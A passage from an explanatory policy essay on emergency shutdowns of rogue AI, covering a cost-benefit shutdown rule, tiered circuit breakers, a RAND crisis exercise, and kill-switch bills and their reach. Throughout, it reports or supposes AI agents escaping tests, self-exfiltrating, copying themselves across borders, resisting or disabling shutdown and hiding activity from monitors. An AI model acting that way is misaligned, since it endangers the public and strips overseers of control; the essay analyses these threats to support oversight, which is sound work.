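In an invented example, cutting a region's networks does 1 unit of harm, and the AI would do 50 units if left alone. The cut would avert 40% of the AI's harm, or 20 units, so it is worthwhile if *p* is above 1/20, or 5%. If fallbacks reduced the harm from the cut, *C*, to 0.2 units, the threshold would fall to 1%.

Delay raises the threshold, because *e* shrinks as the AI spreads. Suppose *e* falls from 0.4 on Monday to 0.1 on Wednesday, which raises the threshold from 5% to 20%. Officials who put *p* at 4% on Monday would hold off. If new evidence raised *p* to 15% by Wednesday, officials following the rule would still hold off, even though the threat had become nearly four times as likely.

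Waiting can still be the better choice. If *p* is 6% on Monday, acting at once has an expected benefit of 0.06 × 20 − 1 = 0.2 units. Suppose a one-day test would settle whether the threat is real, and *e* would fall only to 30% during the test. Waiting for the result and acting only if the threat is real has an expected benefit of 0.06 × (15 − 1) = 0.84 units. Acting at once is better only if *e* would fall below about 9% during the test, so officials need to know how fast the AI is spreading as well as how likely it is to be dangerous.

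They should also compare a drastic measure with narrower ones, not just with doing nothing. Suppose closing one data centre would avert 35% of the harm at a cost of 0.05 units. The regional cut would avert only another 5%, or 2.5 units, and cost 0.95 units more. It is worth choosing over closing the data centre only if *p* is above 38%.

The rule is unreliable because *p* is a guess. A developer's safety team might put it at 10% and a government's advisers at 1%, on opposite sides of the 5% threshold, and neither has a record of past rogue AIs to check against. *D* is an even bigger problem if it includes human extinction. An official who counted extinction as a million units would cut the networks whenever *p* was above one in 400,000, a threshold that almost any rumour could meet.

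One answer is that *C* can include catastrophes too, since a nuclear pulse could start a war and a long blackout could leave a country unable to handle a second emergency. Officials could also demand specific evidence, such as proof that copies of the AI exist outside the developer's machines, before counting the worst outcomes. The rule is more useful for showing which unknown matters most than for deciding the question by itself.

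Gruetzemacher suggests a simpler test, in which authorities would move to a more drastic level of response once the damage to society exceeded roughly the damage that response would do. Taken literally, this would make them act too late, because no shutdown can avert damage that has already happened, and an AI that has done that much damage has probably spread. The test works better if it uses expected damage rather than damage already done.

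### Automatic breakers and authorised steps

Gruetzemacher sorts responses into three classes by how much infrastructure they disrupt. Within each class, he separates accidents from cases where an AI deliberately works against people.

| Class | What it disrupts | Automatic response to an accident | Authorised response to an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One data centre at most | Kill switches, sandboxes, limits on how fast systems may act | Closer monitoring, isolating the system, countermeasure AI |
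| 1 | Cloud regions, networks, robots | Splitting national networks, emergency limits on computing | Shutting down networks, denying computing power, acting with other countries |
| 2 | Power, production and other critical infrastructure | Shutdowns in several countries at once | Shutting down power and production to prevent an existential catastrophe |

In a typical accident, AI systems react to one another faster than people can intervene, as trading programs do in a flash crash. Breaking the connection ends the problem, so Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers that trip automatically and reset quickly, like the halts on stock exchanges. An adversarial AI adapts to each measure, so in that case he wants people to authorise each step, with more senior officials deciding on the more severe ones. Each step would stay in force until somebody verifies that the AI is gone.

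False alarms are a danger in both systems. A breaker that checks for trouble every minute, with a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm each time, would trip by mistake about once every two years. That is tolerable for a research cluster but not for a national power grid. Gruetzemacher generally rules out automatic breakers for Class 2, except when the AI has already damaged people's ability to respond. A capable AI might also learn what trips a breaker and trip it deliberately to cut off a hospital.

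Authorised shutdowns should be false alarms less often, because people check the evidence first, but each false alarm would last longer. Officials would have to show that an AI that never existed was gone before they could reconnect the network.

The evidence is also likely to be weakest when acting would do the most good. Gruetzemacher describes a short "self-exfiltration window", when a capable AI has just escaped but still depends on machines that responders can identify. *e* is high at that point, but responders may have seen only one odd alert. He wants "extremely high-confidence verification" before any Class 2 shutdown and admits that nobody may be able to get it quickly. This is a good reason to take minimally disruptive, reversible Class 0 steps before anyone has to consider Class 2.

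Gruetzemacher acknowledges that he doesn't explain how responders would tell an accident from an adversary. The July 2026 incident with OpenAI's agents sounds like an accident because the agents were trying to do well on a test, but they got back onto the internet days after staff had cut off their first route. Responders may have to choose a method before they know which kind of incident they have.

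### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND tested how officials might make such decisions in an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which Smith and colleagues ran four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Of the 50 players across the four runs, 17 were current or former US government officials, most of whom played in the fourth run, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The players acted as the senior members of the National Security Council and had two hours to advise the president.

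The game began with a cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, carried out through vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread around the world, were taking over factories, and did not communicate with anyone.

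The players' preferred response depended on whom they suspected. If they suspected China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to get ahead of any Chinese move in the Taiwan Strait. If they suspected terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they suspected a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its help at the same time, so a wrong guess about the attacker could ruin the response.

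Players also settled on measures that would make sense whoever was responsible: isolating data centres that might be compromised, strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. The July incident supports this approach, because Hugging Face contained the intrusion before it knew whose agents were involved.

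All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines selectively and thought the government was poorly equipped to do it. They did not know which infrastructure to unplug first, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. Many of the robots would be imported, so foreign manufacturers would have to cooperate. Players also had no way to tell an accident from an attack, no communications that the AI couldn't have compromised, and no backups for finance, food and health care. Two groups discussed how putting shutdown switches in so many products could threaten security and civil rights.

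The players were more willing to take preventive measures, even disruptive ones, when they didn't know whether further attacks were coming. Real officials might be more hesitant, because the players faced no consequences for a mistaken shutdown and knew from the start that they were in a crisis. The exercise is useful evidence about what experienced people would want to know, but it can't show whether any of their measures would have worked.

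### Why people wait

Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* predicts that the people in charge would put off the decision until it was almost too late. Shareholders, employees and customers would know what they stood to lose from a shutdown. Everyone on Earth would share the benefit, but it would only be a smaller chance of a disaster that might not happen anyway. If the shutdown worked, nobody could prove it had been necessary.

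The essay gives the example of NASA's Artemis I rocket. In 2022, managers left it on its launch pad as a hurricane formed, because moving it indoors would have set them back weeks. They kept finding reasons in the forecast to wait, until it was too late to move it. The rocket survived and launched soon afterwards. Each postponement can look reasonable, and a lucky escape makes it easier to postpone again next time.

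Sunk costs add to the reluctance to shut a model down. *C* should include lost future income and harm to customers, but not the billions a company has already spent on training, because leaving the model on won't bring that money back. But a manager who has worked on a model for three years may find it hard to separate past spending from future losses.

The essay's main example is OpenAI's board, which fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back within days. Staff were about to sell shares at an $86 billion valuation, and the sale depended on Altman. A reader replied that the board lost because it never gave a convincing reason, so a board with a good reason might have won. The objection is fair, and firing a person is a loose analogy for stopping a machine. OpenAI's decision in June 2026 to let a suspicious test run continue fits the essay's prediction better.

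Second Thoughts proposes giving the decision to an independent body, probably part of government, with clear criteria and regular rehearsals. The proposal is modeled on the range safety officer, who destroys a rocket if it goes off course. The Fable 5 suspension supports part of this, because Anthropic resisted requests to withdraw the model but complied with an order. A range safety officer has an easier job, though, because a rocket's safe path is known in advance and essential services such as hospitals don't depend on the rocket.

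### Who can order a shutdown today

Developers can stop their own models without asking anyone. Cloud companies can suspend customers that break their terms, and some also sell developers' models. Second Thoughts points out that Microsoft ran its own GPT-4 service, so OpenAI could not have withdrawn that model completely without Microsoft's help.

In the European Union, Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. If the company doesn't comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026 and apply to American companies that offer their models in Europe. But the Commission depends on the company to carry out the recall, and a recall can't retrieve weights that other people have already downloaded.

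The US government has no general power to order an AI model shut down. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as lawmakers noted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*. Export controls govern only foreigners' access to a technology. For copies on other people's computers, the closest existing power is probably a court warrant like the one that let the FBI delete the PlugX malware.

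A 1934 communications law lets the president close wire communication facilities if he proclaims a war or a threat of war. It is doubtful whether Congress meant this to cover the internet, or whether a rogue AI would count as a threat of war.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the companies that sell access to them earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. These companies would have to maintain the ability to stop a model from answering, suspend particular users and shut the model down.

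The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use these controls after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. One kind is unintended behaviour by the AI that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. Other kinds require no damage. They include interfering with a shutdown, hiding activity from a monitor, and pursuing a goal that neither the developer nor the operator intended. Read literally, the last of these would include the agent that kept going to the coin's old spot, if it had cost enough to train.

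An order would have to be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident. When writing the general rules on shutdown controls, the department would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, and it could require ways to move customers to a backup or an older model. But the section on emergency orders doesn't mention this risk. The bill therefore leaves *C* largely to the secretary's judgement in emergencies, when it matters most. Adding *C* to the test for emergency orders would be a simple improvement.

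The company would carry out the order itself. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that Homeland Security would get no direct access to the company's servers. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and records for investigators and warn its users as far as practical. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day. That is about 15 times the daily revenue of a company that earns $500 million a year from its models, but about 15% of the daily revenue of one that earns $50 billion.

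The bill might not have covered the attack its sponsors cited. It excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the Hugging Face breach began in such a test, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that the agents left the test when they broke into a real company. Congress should clarify the exclusion before passing the bill, because several known incidents started in tests.

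Supporters of the House bill include ControlAI and Americans for Responsible Innovation. One statement released by Rep. Ted Lieu's office argues that no current law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models. Another claims that developers with good shutdown controls will be able to move faster and win customers in riskier markets. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the concern that an order could interrupt businesses that rely on a model.

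On November 26 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. Otherwise its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, when Democrats will control both chambers and Lieu will be part of the House leadership. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the new majorities to press for rules on frontier models, but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain because Republicans hold the White House.

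### Other bills, and California's plan

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States and leave the company to decide when to use it. He asked the Senate on September 16 to advance the bill by unanimous consent, and Senator Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, objected, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). One objection blocks such a request, so the Senate has not voted the bill down.

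Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks first. His objection is reasonable against a mandate with no clear limits, but weaker against the AI Kill Switch Act, because its cost and revenue thresholds exclude most medical software.

The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, concerns organisations that use AI agents. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write guidelines for finding agents on a network, verifying who built them and monitoring what they do. IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026) adds that the standards would cover shutting agents down in government and company networks. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would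 let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

California may act sooner. Governor Gavin Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26, issued in September, set a November 16 deadline for recommendations on emergency shutoffs. *California AI Kill Switch Order Sets Nov 16 Deadline* (Mills, 2026) describes the order as filling a gap left by federal inaction. A four-person panel of experts drew up the recommendations. State officials could order an immediate shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Developers would have to show they can shut their models down, and would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident instead of the current 15 days.

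*كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, describes recommendations under which companies would prepare their shutdown procedures with cloud providers, and independent experts would regularly test whether a model could resist them or copy itself elsewhere. A shutdown order would stay in force while the company appealed. The recommendations are not law, and legislators can introduce bills from December 7.

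### Which copies would these laws reach?

| Proposal | AI on its developer's machines | AI that others depend on | Copies elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Yes, except perhaps during tests | Yes, including steps short of a shutdown | Only if another large provider runs them as a service |
| AI Emergency Button Act | If the company chooses to act | If the company chooses to act | Probably not |
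| Stop Rogue AI Act | Standards, not orders | Standards for organisations that use agents | May help organisations find agents on their own networks |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, for development | Unclear | No |
| California's recommendations | Yes, if the company refuses to act | Yes, as a last resort | Perhaps, with cloud providers' help |

An AI that gained unauthorised access to its own weights would trigger the AI Kill Switch Act, but the resulting order would bind only a company that meets the bill's thresholds. If the AI had already sent its weights to a hacked server in a small firm, the developer could comply fully by shutting down its own service, and that copy would keep running. Semafor similarly objected in July that a clever model might copy itself across the internet or disable the switch. According to Al Bayan, the California report also concedes that models already on independent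 outside servers would be difficult to stop.

The bills could still help, because most of the incidents so far involved agents on their developers' machines, where an early order could have stopped them. But a law meant for escaped copies would also have to give someone authority over cloud providers, data centres and, with a court's approval, infected computers.

### Misuse and neglect

A government that can switch off an AI for safety can also do so for other reasons, such as punishing a company that criticised it or removing a popular chatbot before an election. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, published in the legal publication *Lawfare*, Kevin Frazier (2026) warns that it is still "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified.

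The AI Kill Switch Act has some safeguards. The secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, report each order to Congress, and answer a company's request for reconsideration within five days. A company could also go to a federal appeals court. But the order stays in force while the secretary reconsiders it, and if the secretary doesn't respond within five days, the request counts as refused. The bill sets no deadline for the report to Congress and no expiry date for orders. Orders would be harder to abuse if they lapsed after a week unless a judge renewed them, and a judge could keep renewing one while there was evidence that copies of the AI were still running.

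An official could also fail to order a necessary shutdown because they don't believe in the threat. In September, President Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". California's plan would give the state the power to act if the federal government didn't.

Letting more governments order a shutdown would also make a mistaken one more likely. If each of 50 states had an independent 1% chance of ordering a mistaken shutdown in a given year, the chance of at least one would be about 40%. Broadband Breakfast reports that the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in several areas, while under a November summary from one of its sponsors, states could keep stricter laws. Lieu also wants federal rules to be a minimum.

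### Acting across borders

No national law can deal with an AI that has copied itself to several countries. Gruetzemacher calls this a major gap in his own framework, because a country facing such an AI would need other countries' cooperation or would have to violate their sovereignty. He lists simultaneous shutdowns and advance agreements to disconnect networks between countries, but doesn't explain how governments would negotiate them.

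Each government would bear most of the harm of its own shutdown, while much of the benefit would go to other countries, so each would be tempted to wait for others to act first. A single holdout could undo the others' work. If ten countries each had a tenth of the copies and nine shut theirs down completely, the remaining copies could regrow to the original number in about ten days, assuming they doubled every three days and could find enough machines. Quick agreement would be hard even among willing governments. If each of the ten had an independent 90% chance of agreeing within a day, there would be only about a 35% chance that all of them did.

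Rivals would also worry about what the others might do in the meantime. The players in RAND's exercise wanted to set up a back channel to China before any crisis, to coordinate against a rogue AI. They also wanted ways to deter China and other states from taking advantage while the United States was busy. Those aims conflict, because military moves meant as deterrence could persuade Beijing that the talk of a rogue AI was a pretext.

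Governments could reduce these problems by agreeing in advance on what evidence they would share, who could ask for a shutdown and which narrow measures each would take at once. Isolating a data centre that another country had identified would be a good first measure, because it does little harm if the warning is false. Governments would find it much harder to agree on shutting down whole networks or power grids, and one that had signed such an agreement might still refuse to carry it out.
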